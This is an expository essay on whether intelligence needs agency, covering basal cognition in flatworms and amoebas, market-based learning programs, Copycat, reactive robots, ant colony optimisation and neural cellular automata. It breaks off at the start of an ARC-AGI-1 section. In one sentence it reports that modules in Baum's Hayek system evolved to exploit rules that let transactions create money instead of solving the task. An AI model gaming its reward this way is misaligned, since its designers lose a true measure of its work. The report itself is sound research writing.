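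Their simplest case is an amoeba that follows a chemical trace to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. If it wandered at random, it would take roughly $L^2/D$ to get there, where $L$ is the distance and $D$ measures how fast the cell spreads out as it wanders. With $D$ at 35 square micrometres per minute, this gives 10,000 / 35, or about 286 minutes (17,000 seconds). Real amoebas take about 100 seconds, so the ratio is about 170 and $K$ is about 2.2.

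They then apply the measure to the barium experiment. Suppose that tolerance requires the right change in 10 of the 2,700 genes whose activity changed. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 10 genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all, compared with the worm's 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. $K$ is then about 21. (Chis-Ciure and Levin also describe the saving as "ten-billion-fold", but their own figures give a factor of about 10²¹.)

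This number depends heavily on the assumptions. If one combination in a million would have worked, $K$ would fall by about 6. The number of candidate genes matters even more, and a later experiment from Levin's laboratory found far fewer. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, measured gene activity in individual worms, whereas the earlier study pooled them. They found that 132 genes differed in activity between untreated worms and worms that had regrown their heads in barium. Choosing 10 genes from 132 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which would reduce $K$ from 21 to about 8. The comparison is not exact, because the later study used whole worms and a different threshold for counting a gene as changed.

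Kapsetaki and colleagues also compared untreated worms that had recently regrown from tail pieces with worms that had not divided. The two groups differed in the activity of 1,853 genes, many more than barium had changed, so studies of barium tolerance need to separate the effects of the chemical from those of regrowth. The barium worms mostly arrived at a common pattern of gene activity, with a possible variant, and living alone or in groups of 30 made little difference. Each worm may have found the same good solution, or the worms may share an inherited response to disturbed voltages and do very little searching.

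$K$ doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because an inherited shortcut saves as much time as a discovered one. It may not even distinguish organisms from rocks. A rock rolling downhill reaches the bottom much sooner than one that moves at random, so its $K$ seems to be positive. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that the random searcher has to obey the same physical constraints as the rock, including gravity, so the rock's $K$ is zero. But they would then need a reason to count gravity as a constraint on the rock while counting an amoeba's chemistry as part of its strategy.

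Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that the measure is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison. They argue that using it at least makes people state their assumptions, and that the results can be compared and refuted. That seems right, as the change from 21 to 8 illustrates. But the number measures how well a system reaches a goal that an observer has specified, and it can't establish that the system has a goal.

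### Learning all the way down

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why agents at every scale might be useful. It defines intelligence as adaptability, meaning how few examples and how little energy a system needs to learn something new, and compares how living things and computers divide up the work of adapting.

Animals and computers both consist of layers. Cells form organs, and organs form an animal. In a computer, an AI model relies on a software library, which relies on lower-level software, which runs on a chip. Every layer of an animal can adapt, but in a computer usually only the top layer learns. A graphics chip removed from a computer does nothing until someone reconnects it, whereas a living cell continues to act by itself. Bennett describes this as the difference between delegating work and delegating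 control.

Bennett's argument rests on what he calls the weakness of a policy, the number of behaviours it allows. Suppose a bee has found nectar only in red flowers and only in the morning. "Visit red flowers in the morning" and "visit red flowers" both fit its experience, but the second is weaker because it also allows visits in the afternoon. Bennett argues that among policies that fit the past equally well, the weakest is the most likely to work on a new task. This departs from Legg and Hutter, who favoured simplicity. In earlier experiments he cites, a system that preferred weak policies did 110 to 500 per cent better than one that preferred simple ones.

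The last step in Bennett's argument is that a layer's behaviour determines what the layer above can do, so a layer can adopt a very weak policy only if the layer below has a weak enough one. A computer's chip has a fixed set of instructions, and everything above it has to use them even when others would suit the task better. A body, by contrast, can adjust its lower layers to suit the higher ones. Bennett concludes that designers who want adaptability should delegate control to the lowest layer they can.

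The argument supports only a claim about efficiency, because a fixed chip can still run any program, and Bennett accepts that it might reproduce every high-level behaviour we can think of. He calls his results purely theoretical, and they don't show how much a fixed layer reduces adaptability in practice. If the reduction is small, faster chips and more data could make up for it.

Delegation has its own risk, which Bennett compares to cancer. If the demands on a group become so strict that no shared policy can meet them all, the group can continue only by shedding a part, which is then free to pursue its own ends. He therefore recommends leaving the parts more freedom than they need. Levin's account of cancer puts more weight on the loss of communication. The two accounts are compatible, but Bennett's suggests that a designer should loosen constraints, while Levin's suggests improving the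 signals.

### A body of agents

According to *Looking for keys in model organisms*, Levin views biological systems as made up of agentic and cognitive parts. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he extends this view to every mind, including the human one: "All intelligences, rather, are collective." If he is right, people are agents with no leader among their parts.

A flatworm's tissue is a non-agent only in the sense that it lacks a central controller. In Levin's view, its pattern of voltages represents a goal, and the tissue has a boundary, which can move as cells join or leave the collective. Such a distributed system consists of agents and may well be an agent itself. Although its intelligence is very unlike a human mind's, it is not a model of intelligence without agency.

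Agents don't always add up to a larger agent, as the traders in a market show. Pezzulo and Levin accept that groups of cells can fall into conflict or break apart, and they attribute a collective's abilities to the integration and alignment of its parts. By their account, a machine built from many small agents that never form a larger one would lack the shared goals that let cells build a limb.

### Only what makes itself can act for itself

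In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) agrees with Levin that a bacterium is an agent but disagrees with him about nearly all artificial systems. He bases agency on autopoiesis, the self-production of living systems.

He explains this with a single cell. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats. These fold or assemble into working structures, but only because the cell keeps its interior in a suitable chemical state. It maintains that state by controlling what passes through its membrane, and the membrane and its gates are made of the proteins and fats that metabolism produced. Each process depends on the others and helps sustain them. A candle flame also maintains itself by using up energy, but it doesn't build the conditions for its own existence in this way.

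For Jaeger, the cell's first goal is to keep this loop going, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium swimming towards food acts on its own behalf, without needing thoughts or intentions, whereas a program acts on behalf of whoever supplied its objective, data and computer. Programmers have simulated self-producing systems, but Jaeger points out that a program doesn't manufacture the hardware it runs on, while a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them. He also argues that a program operates in a "small world" where somebody has already defined every problem. Organisms have to work out which problems matter, using scarce and misleading information.

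Jaeger concludes that general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from algorithms, and that if anyone does create it, it will come from a biological laboratory. He reaches this conclusion partly because he defines general intelligence as requiring the ability to set one's own goals. His definition also requires the ability to deal with ill-defined situations, and the best models' scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI has improved at this since he wrote. Jaeger could reply that the games are still small worlds because their designers defined them in advance. But this reply makes it harder to say what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong.

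Pezzulo and Levin regard self-production as fundamental to life but do not require it of machines. They call autonomy a precondition for everything else in organisms, but "not necessarily in artificial systems". They suggest that even a simple sorting algorithm might show some flexibility, for example by working around a defect, and that researchers should test whether it does.

Neither view supports the idea of a general intelligence that is not an agent. Levin finds agents throughout the living systems that were supposed to lack them, and Jaeger denies that a machine without agency could have general intelligence. If a reader accepted Jaeger's definition of an agent but rejected his definition of general intelligence, a broadly capable machine that didn't produce itself would count as a general intelligence without agency. But so would an ordinary AI agent with a central controller and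 a written goal, so this reading would give no special reason to copy an ant colony or a tissue.

### Is "cognition" the right word?

Other critics object to the whole vocabulary. Chis-Ciure and Levin report the philosopher Fred Adams's argument that researchers in basal cognition use words such as "learning", "memory" and "decision" so broadly that they no longer refer to anything mental. Adams thinks genuine cognition requires representations that are about something, can be wrong, and present their object in a particular way. Because of the third feature, a person can believe that the man at the bar is a doctor without believing that their neighbour is a doctor, even if the man at the bar is their neighbour.

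Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with the example of the two-headed flatworms. The voltage pattern is about a future body, and tissues can make mistakes when they read such patterns. This partly meets Adams's first two conditions, though a thermostat's dial is also "about" a temperature that the room may not have. It is much less clear that the worm meets the third, because nobody has shown that its tissue can represent the same head under two descriptions and respond differently to each.

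Some of the experimental evidence is also in doubt. Loy and colleagues reviewed a century of work on learning in single-celled organisms, including slime moulds, and found that some reports of associative learning had failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction, but they warn against requiring cells to meet criteria that researchers developed for animals with brains. This warning is reasonable up to a point, but if researchers relax the criteria whenever a cell fails them, no result could count against the claim that cells learn.

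Botanists have had a similar dispute. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Taiz and colleagues argued that supporters of plant consciousness overlook how complex brains had to become before consciousness could evolve. They adopted criteria for consciousness that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses meet. A plant or a tissue could fail to meet these criteria and still pursue goals in Levin's sense. Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about consciousness in cells, though they want people to take the possibility seriously.

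### Does a statistical boundary make a self?

If agents exist at every scale, there should be a way to say where each one begins and ends. Pezzulo and Levin use the Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. The blanket of a bacterium includes sensory states, such as the state of its receptors, and active states, such as the motion of its tail. In symbols,

$$p(i, e \mid b) = p(i \mid b)\; p(e \mid b)$$

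where $i$ stands for the internal states, $e$ for the external states and $b$ for the blanket. The equation means that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Pezzulo and Levin describe cells as having blankets that nest inside the larger blankets of tissues and animals, with each level keeping some independence.

Markov blankets are too common to identify agents. Suppose that each day's weather depends only on the weather of the day before. Tuesday and Thursday then form a Markov blanket around Wednesday, because anyone who knows the weather on those two days learns nothing more about Wednesday's from the rest of the week, yet Wednesday is not an agent. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) makes a version of this objection. It distinguishes the blanket as a tool for reasoning about a statistical model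 from the blanket as a real boundary between an organism and the world, and argues that the mathematics of the statistical tool doesn't establish that such a boundary exists.

Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge criticism of this kind. They call nesting only one possible statistical description, and say that researchers still debate how far it extends from cells to whole animals and societies. They also think that other processes, such as autopoiesis, create an organism's boundary, which the blanket then describes. This position is more defensible, but it means researchers can't use the blanket to discover agents.

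### A test by results

Chis-Ciure and Levin treat descriptions of a tissue as an agent as relative to an observer, much as Abel and colleagues do, and don't claim that one answer is correct. They hold that such a description is justified if it leads to discoveries that the usual language of chemistry would not. Levin points to practical results. A treatment lasting only 24 hours can start a frog regrowing a leg, which then takes a year and a half, and a simple voltage pattern can cause an eye to form elsewhere on a frog's body.

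These results are impressive, but it is hard to tell how much describing tissue as an agent contributed to them. Levin's team thought of the flatworm's voltages as a memory, altered them, and found that the worms later grew two heads. A biologist who thought of the voltages as a switch could have planned the same experiment. Its success is strong evidence that voltages control regeneration, but much weaker evidence that the tissue remembers or wants anything.

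A fairer test would use each description to predict an experiment's outcome in advance, then see which prediction was right. Pezzulo and Levin propose a research programme that could provide such a test. Researchers would disturb organisms and machines in comparable ways, study how they fail, and check whether their abilities carry over to changed conditions. They would also have to establish whether each system generates its own goals or inherits them from someone else.

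## What happened when engineers wrote the local rules by hand?

Since the 1970s, engineers have built programs and robots from parts that follow local rules, with no part in charge. Some wrote every rule themselves, while others wrote only the rules by which the parts compete and let the parts change by trial and error.

### Rules that pay each other

In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland invented classifier systems, programs made of many simple rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as "if the door is open, go through it". Several rules may match the same situation, so the program has to choose among them. It also has to work out which rules deserve credit or blame for a result, a problem called credit assignment. For example, if a robot is rewarded for reaching its charger, the rule that opened a door two steps earlier deserves some of the credit.

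Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described a way to handle both problems with a kind of market. Every rule has a strength, a number that estimates how useful it is. The rules that match the situation make bids, and the highest bidders act. A rule's bid is

$$b = c \times r \times s$$

where $s$ is its strength, $r$ measures how specific its condition is, and $c$ is a constant such as 1/4 or 1/8. The program subtracts the bid from the rule's strength and adds it to the strength of the rules that set up its condition. When a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it equally.

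Suppose a robot needs three rules in a row: go to the door, open it, and drive through to the charger. Each rule starts with a strength of 64 and bids a quarter of its strength, and reaching the charger earns a reward of 64. In the first round, each rule gives up 16. The first two each get 16 back from the rule that follows, and the third gets the reward.

| After round | Go to the door | Open the door | Drive through |
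|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 112 |
| 2 | 64 | 76 | 148 |
| 3 | 67 | 94 | 175 |

The last rule gains 48 in the first round. The middle rule gains nothing until the second round, when it gains 12, and the first rule gains nothing until the third, when it gains 3. If the robot repeated the sequence for long enough, all three strengths would settle at 256, where each rule bids 64 and passes back the whole reward. But each extra rule in the chain delays the earliest rule's first gain by a round and divides it by four. In a chain of ten rules, the earliest would gain nothing for nine rounds and then less than 0.0002 in the tenth.

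Credit can also fade permanently if the chain sometimes breaks. If each rule leads to the right next rule only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, its bid will settle at 80 per cent of the next rule's bid. A rule ten links before the last will then bid only about 11 per cent as much as the last one, so a useless competing rule could easily outbid it.

Holland knew about the delay but thought some rules could bridge a long chain. A general "going home" rule, for example, might stay active from the start of a journey to the end. It would gain strength as soon as the reward arrived, and on the next journey it would pass more strength to the rule that activated it. He also expected useful hierarchies of rules to form. A general rule that is often wrong can survive alongside a more specific rule for the exceptions, because the specific rule outbids it in those cases and so keeps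 it from losing strength. He supported these ideas with reasoning rather than an experiment.

Classifier systems did not live up to these hopes. Baum and Durdanovic judged in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) that classifier systems had never succeeded in chaining rules together to solve interesting problems. Interest in them had faded by the early 1990s and revived after 1995, when Stewart Wilson introduced a version that rates a rule by how accurately it predicts its reward. Researchers still use descendants of that version, often to find readable rules in data.

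### Property rights for programs

Eric Baum thought Holland's market failed because it had no property rights. If two rules are active when a reward of 64 arrives, each gets 32, even if one contributed nothing. A rule can therefore collect rewards by being active at the right moment while making the whole system worse.

Baum named his own program Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central planner could collect. The program consists of modules, small pieces of code that each have some wealth, and it repeatedly auctions control of the whole task to one of them. Each module bids the estimated value of the state its actions would produce, up to its wealth. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward as well as the next winner's bid. If a module buys control for 50 and improves the situation so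 that the next module pays 60, it earns 10. If the next module pays only 45, it loses 5.

Profitable modules create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits, while the program deletes modules that lose their starting capital. Apart from a small tax on computing time, all the money a module pays goes to other modules. Baum and Durdanovic argue that under these conditions, if modules make only profitable trades, a new module can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system gets from the world.

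This also makes credit fade less. Each module bids its estimate of value instead of a fixed fraction of its wealth, so an accurate bid can pass back nearly all of the expected reward at once. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Baum with observing that a module's best bid equals the expected long-run reward from its action. Each module can also carry out many actions in one turn, so credit passes through fewer modules.

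Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek by having it copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks. It earned a reward only if it finished the copy and declared it done. Its best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with stacks 200 blocks high. The modules had evolved a division of labour in which a few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand tried different ways of adding the right ones, and others declared the job done.

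These results got much worse when the researchers changed the market's rules. When they let transactions create money, the modules evolved to exploit that instead of stacking blocks. When money leaked out too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random code. When the researchers chose the winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, as one later classifier system did, Hayek never solved problems with more than six blocks. This is good evidence that the rules of exchange mattered, not just the number of modules.

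The 200-block result depended on a function, supplied by the researchers, that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, Hayek reached about 50 blocks. A version that learned the function ran so slowly that after a week of computing it consistently solved only 20-block problems. Still, the other methods the researchers tried reached at most eight blocks, even with the function. On a Rubik's cube, Hayek made progress under every scheme they tried but then got stuck, typically with about half the cube solved.

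Others had trouble getting similar results. In 2001, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version of Hayek, with some changes, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. They found it hard to keep stable, and it typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks, though it did learn to use a one-bit memory to find food in a tiny maze.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) revived the idea in *Economy of Minds*, replacing Baum's modules with prompts to a language model. Each prompt specifies when to act and what to do, and has a fixed bid. The system copies wealthy prompts with small changes and replaces bankrupt ones with corrected versions. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of prompts limited to short answers improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run, but the average across runs was 43.9 per cent. The same model working alone scored 51.9 per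 cent.

The full system averaged 52.5 per cent on questions about company finances, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with every tool. Removing the auctions reduced the average by 4.5 points, but removing the step that corrected failed prompts reduced it by 26.5. The market therefore seems to have helped much less than rewriting prompts that had failed.

### Copycat and the temperature of a search

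Holland and Baum wanted their systems to learn, but Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote the parts of Copycat, their letter-string program, by hand. They wanted to show how a mind might notice an analogy without anything directing the search. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, Mitchell (2001) describes puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *mrrjjj* change to?"

A common answer is *mrrkkk*, which replaces each letter in the last group with the next letter of the alphabet. A subtler answer is *mrrjjjj*. The groups in *mrrjjj* have lengths 1, 2 and 3, which increase one step at a time like the letters in *abc*, so the last length should change from 3 to 4.

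Copycat searches with many small programs called codelets. Each looks at part of the puzzle and may propose a link, a group or a rule, which other codelets strengthen or destroy. A network of concepts such as "successor" and "sameness" influences what the codelets look for. A number called the temperature measures how little order the program has found. Codelets choose almost at random when it is high and increasingly favour the most promising structures as it falls.

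In a run that Mitchell describes, the temperature starts at 100. After 30 codelets, the program has linked two neighbouring *j*s as the same letter, which makes it search for sameness elsewhere, and the temperature is 94. After 96 codelets, it has found that *abc* follows the alphabet, and the temperature is 76. It then groups the *j*s and forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", which lowers the temperature to 53. By chance, a worse rule, "replace the rightmost letter by *d*", displaces this one for a while, and the temperature rises to 58.

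The program still can't find a pattern that covers all of *mrrjjj*. Because it has already grouped the *r*s and the *j*s, it tries the unlikely idea of treating the single *m* as a group of one. This leads it to consider the lengths of the groups. Codelets link the lengths 1 and 2, and the temperature falls to 36. If the program stopped here, it would answer *mrrkkk*. Instead it links 2 to 3 and describes the whole string as a rising sequence of lengths. A stray codelet breaks a useful link between *c* and the group of *j*s, but others soon restore it. The temperature falls to 11, and Copycat answers *mrrjjjj*.

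That run was unusual. In 1,000 runs, Copycat answered *mrrkkk* 705 times and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times. The average final temperature was 43 for *mrrkkk* and 21 for *mrrjjjj*. A lower temperature indicates a better answer by the program's own measure, so Copycat seldom finds its best answer.

Copycat shows that competition among small parts can produce something like a change of viewpoint, which is harder than choosing between two routes to food. But its control is not purely local, because the temperature depends on the whole puzzle and affects every codelet. Hofstadter and Mitchell also supplied all the concepts. Later programs of this kind matched objects on an imaginary café table and designed typefaces on a grid. Mitchell believed the approach would work in more realistic situations with many more concepts, but acknowledged that this had not yet been shown.

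### Robots without a central model

In the 1980s, most robotics researchers expected a robot to build a model of its surroundings, use it to plan, and then act. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this made robots slow and fragile. He built his in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The bottom layer of one early robot kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override the signals in a lower one, but the lower layers kept working if a higher one failed.

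Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers, so the arm could trigger the grasp by moving the hand around a can, without sending the hand a signal. This resembles stigmergy among ants.

Brooks defended this approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that a robot with good sensors can use the world as its own model, since the world is always up to date. He also noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings well, but comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert reasoning. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly easy to add once a robot could move and sense well.

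The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied the same year in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses are tuned to the right features of its environment. But he argued that concepts are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, and make others much easier. When a person needs to predict what someone else will do, prepare for something not yet in sight, or follow a new recipe, the present surroundings don't contain enough information to determine the right action.

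Kirsh's objection is strong against robots that only react, but weaker against distributed control in general. Maja Matarić, a student of Brooks, built a robot called Toto that stored a map as a network of small processes, one for each landmark. To send Toto somewhere, she activated the process for the destination, and the signal spread through the network to guide the robot there. Kirsh was right that the task needed a model, but Toto's model was spread across the network, and the robot could plan a route without any central part reading the map.

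Brooks also admitted that he didn't know how many layers an engineer could add before their interactions became too complex to manage. In the 1990s, his group tried to extend the approach to a humanoid robot, Cog, which never came close to human intelligence. The approach worked better in simple machines. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002. Early models cleaned a room without a map, by moving in spirals, following walls and changing direction after a collision. In 2015, iRobot introduced a Roomba that built a map, which let it clean in orderly rows and return to places it had missed.

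### Artificial ants on delivery routes

Marco Dorigo, then a doctoral student in Milan, used the trail-laying of real ants to design a method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. He and his colleagues developed this method, ant colony optimisation, in the early 1990s. Each artificial ant builds a tour one city at a time. The probability that an ant in city $i$ goes next to city $j$ is

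$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{ij})^{\beta}}{\sum_{l}\tau_{il}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{il})^{\beta}}$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the strength of the trail between the two cities and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The sum covers all the cities that the ant has yet to visit. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the trail and the distance matter.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 2, and two cities remain. One is 10 kilometres away with a trail of 1, and the other is 20 kilometres away with a trail of 3. Their scores are 1/100 and 3/400, so the ant chooses the nearer city with a probability of 57 per cent. If the trail to the farther city doubles to 6, its score becomes 6/400, and the ant chooses it with a probability of 60 per cent. The trail can make up for a long distance if earlier ants found that a long step led to a short tour overall.

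After all the ants have finished their tours, the program weakens every trail by a fixed percentage. It then strengthens the links in each tour by an amount inversely proportional to the tour's length. Each simulated ant stores where it has been, has access to every distance, and marks a route only after measuring its length. Real ants do none of this when they choose a branch of a bridge, so the method works partly because Dorigo departed from the biology.

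The first version of ant colony optimisation did well on problems with a few dozen cities but fell behind specialised methods on larger ones. Later versions add a local search, which improves each finished tour by swapping a few links at a time, and much of the quality of their results comes from this step. Specialised solvers are still far ahead, and some can also prove that a tour is the shortest possible, which ant colony optimisation cannot. In 2006, a team used a program called Concorde to prove this for a tour through 85,900 points, in a problem from computer chip manufacturing.

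The method is more useful for problems that have awkward extra conditions, such as delivery time windows or jobs that must be done in a certain order, and no mature specialised solver. It can also suit problems that change. Gershenson argues that if a problem changes faster than anyone can optimise a solution, a self-organising system may do better because its parts keep adjusting. In 1998, Gianni Di Caro and Dorigo used artificial ants to route data through simulated networks. The ants outperformed several standard methods, though the internet's main routing protocols do not work this way.

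The success of ant colony optimisation encouraged many imitators, who named their algorithms after bats, wolves, fireflies and drops of water. Kenneth Sörensen criticised this trend in his 2015 paper *Metaheuristics: The Metaphor Exposed*. He argued that the methods behind new metaphors are often known ones under new names, and that researchers publish them after showing only that they beat a few weak rivals. One of the best-known cases is harmony search, which its inventors compared to jazz musicians improvising. Dennis Weyland argued in 2010 that it was a special case of evolution strategies, a method from the 1960s and 1970s, but one of harmony search's inventors disputed this.

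Sörensen did not rule out nature as a source of good ideas, and ant colony optimisation withstands his criticism fairly well. Its formula describes a definite procedure that a reader can understand without any mention of ants. Dorigo later joined the critics, showing with Christian Camacho-Villalón and Thomas Stützle that the main parts of the "intelligent water drops" algorithm were already present in ant colony optimisation. A method's resemblance to a living system is therefore not evidence that it is new or effective.

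### Working back from the result to the rules

Finding local rules that produce a wanted result is much harder than running a given set of rules to see what happens. In an experiment by Kwee and colleagues, their version of Hayek built stacks of up to 30 blocks when they wrote five known modules into it by hand, but stacks of no more than five blocks when it had to find suitable modules itself.

A simpler example is a row of cells, each either black or white. All the cells change at once, each according to its own colour and the colours of the three cells on either side. As in the liquid-brain simulation, the task is for every cell to end up the colour that was more common at the start. Cells that copy the majority around them usually fail, as the parts that stayed still did in that simulation, because they freeze into black and white patches.

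A rule has to give an answer for each of the 128 possible patterns of seven cells, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A computer that tested a billion rules per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. In 1978, Peter Gács and two colleagues devised a rule that works much better than copying the majority. A white cell takes the majority colour among itself, its nearest neighbour on the left and the third cell on the left, while a black cell does the same on the right. In a row of 149 cells, this gives the right answer for about 82 per cent of random starting patterns. Its inventors had designed it to study how a system can compute reliably with faulty parts, not for this task. In 1995, Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no rule of this kind gets every case right.

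A programmer can usually divide a job into pieces and test each one separately. This works less well for local rules, because what a rule does depends on all the others. Baum and Durdanovic point out that in their market, a person who wants one rule to take priority over another will naturally give it a higher bid. But a rule stays solvent only if the rules that act after it bid more, on average, than it does, so many sets of rules will go bankrupt even though each rule makes sense by itself. Gershenson adds that science still lacks a general framework for describing, understanding and controlling complex systems, so a designer has few ways to predict such effects without running the system.

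The more successful engineers mostly avoided working backwards from the result. Dorigo began with a rule that natural selection had already produced. Brooks added each layer only after the layers below it worked on a real robot, which kept the interactions between layers manageable for simple tasks but not for a humanoid. Baum wrote the rules of the market and let the modules evolve. His approach is closest to the one that came to dominate AI, in which engineers specify how to score a result and let a computer adjust the rules through training.

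## Can the local rules be learned instead?

Training can find local rules that nobody has managed to write by hand. The main example is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all apply the same small trained neural network to their neighbourhood. Such grids have learned to grow pictures, find paths through mazes and solve some of the puzzles that researchers use to test general AI. But training uses information from the whole grid, so it is debatable how far control has been spread out.

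### Growing a butterfly

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) traces the idea to the 1940s. The best-known example is the Game of Life, in which every cell is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) point out in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* that even a grid this simple has 2⁵¹² possible rules.

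Researchers had usually picked a rule and watched what it did. In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev of Google and colleagues, including Levin, instead started with the picture they wanted and trained a neural network to act as a rule that would produce it (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

In their design, each cell's state is a list of 16 numbers. Four of them give the cell's colour and opacity, and the other 12 are hidden values that can carry signals. At each step, a cell reads its own state and how each number changes from left to right and from top to bottom across its neighbours, which makes 48 inputs. *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* explains that fixed filters measure these changes because living cells often have only chemical gradients to guide them. The network then turns the 48 inputs into 16 adjustments:

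$$s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + m_i(t)\, f(z_i(t))$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of cell $i$, $z_i$ is its input, and $f$ is the network, which is the same for every cell. Each $m_i$ is randomly 1 or 0, so only some cells change at each step. *Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation* notes that the cells would need a shared clock to all change together. Without one, a cell sometimes acts on information that is several steps old.

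Training begins with a single live cell. The computer runs the rule for several dozen steps, compares every cell's colour with the target picture, and adds up the squared errors. It then uses backpropagation through time, working backwards through the steps to calculate how each of the network's roughly 8,000 weights affected the total. The computer changes every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process thousands of times.

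A chain of three cells shows what the calculation involves. Suppose a signal of 1 enters the chain, each cell multiplies it by the same weight $w$, and the last cell should end up at 1. If $w$ is 0.8, the last cell ends up at 0.8³, or about 0.51. The squared error is $(w^3 - 1)^2$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $2(w^3 - 1) \times 3w^2$, or about −1.87. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from $w$ gives about 0.987, which brings the last cell to about 0.96. The first cell could not calculate this correction from what it senses, because the correction depends on the error at the far end of the chain.

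An automaton trained only to reach a picture may keep changing after it does. The researchers therefore started some training runs from finished pictures and others from damaged ones, and the cells learned to maintain the picture and regrow missing parts. According to Quanta Magazine, Mordvintsev's first butterflies had regenerated without being trained to.

The self-repair is striking, but each rule grows only one picture. The pictures were 40 × 40 pixels with four values per pixel, so storing one directly would take 6,400 numbers, fewer than the network has weights. The cells also get their orientation from outside, because the filters line up with the grid and give every cell the same "up". If researchers rotate the filters, the picture grows at an angle.

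Backpropagation also needs a record of the grid's state at every step. *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (2026) says that this memory use and slow communication between cells largely confined early automata to toy problems. A grid twice as wide needs four times the memory and training time, according to *Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), and information still moves only one cell per step.

### From pictures to mazes

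Some automata have learned a procedure that works far beyond their training examples. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained an automaton with about 10,000 weights for three minutes on mazes 9 cells wide. It solved every test maze 201 cells wide, about 500 times the area, although it needed 13,000 steps. A network with 784,000 weights solved 74 per cent of these larger mazes. In the automaton, activity spreads along every corridor and then retreats from the dead ends, much as a slime mould does. A rule that handles one junction correctly can handle them all, so a larger maze mainly takes longer.

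When Etcheverry and colleagues wiped circular patches of the same automaton's grid partway through a run, the cells rebuilt the lost parts of the path. When cells that already had high-confidence answers updated half as often as the rest, the grid recovered and solved the maze with about half as many cell updates.

Local rules suit Sudoku less well, because each digit depends on a whole row, column and box, while a cell gets information only from its immediate neighbours. An automaton solved 92.7 per cent of very hard puzzles when the researchers ran it 512 times and took the most confident answer. A model in which every cell can get information from every other cell solved 98.8 per cent with 100 runs.

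Spitznagel and Keuper let each cell learn which other cells to read from, including distant ones. After training on Sudoku, the cells read along rows, columns and boxes without having been programmed to. Spitznagel and Keuper report better results than several earlier methods. They also believe they were the first to use neural cellular automata for spatial reasoning, but others had trained such automata on mazes by 2023. Because these cells can read from across the grid, their success is partly evidence that long-range connections help.

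Training can also fail badly. *CellARC* (2025) tests models on puzzles generated by cellular automata. A small neural cellular automaton never got more than 25 per cent of the cells right, and larger ones ran out of memory. Always guessing the most frequent value got 50.4 per cent right on familiar kinds of puzzle and 28.2 per cent on less familiar ones. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did not do much better, with 58.0 and 32.4 per cent. Since a local rule had produced the puzzles, the neural cellular automaton probably failed because it was hard to train.

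### Half of ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a better test of generality, because each puzzle has its own logic. François Chollet published it in 2019, before the game-based ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then change a new grid in the same way.

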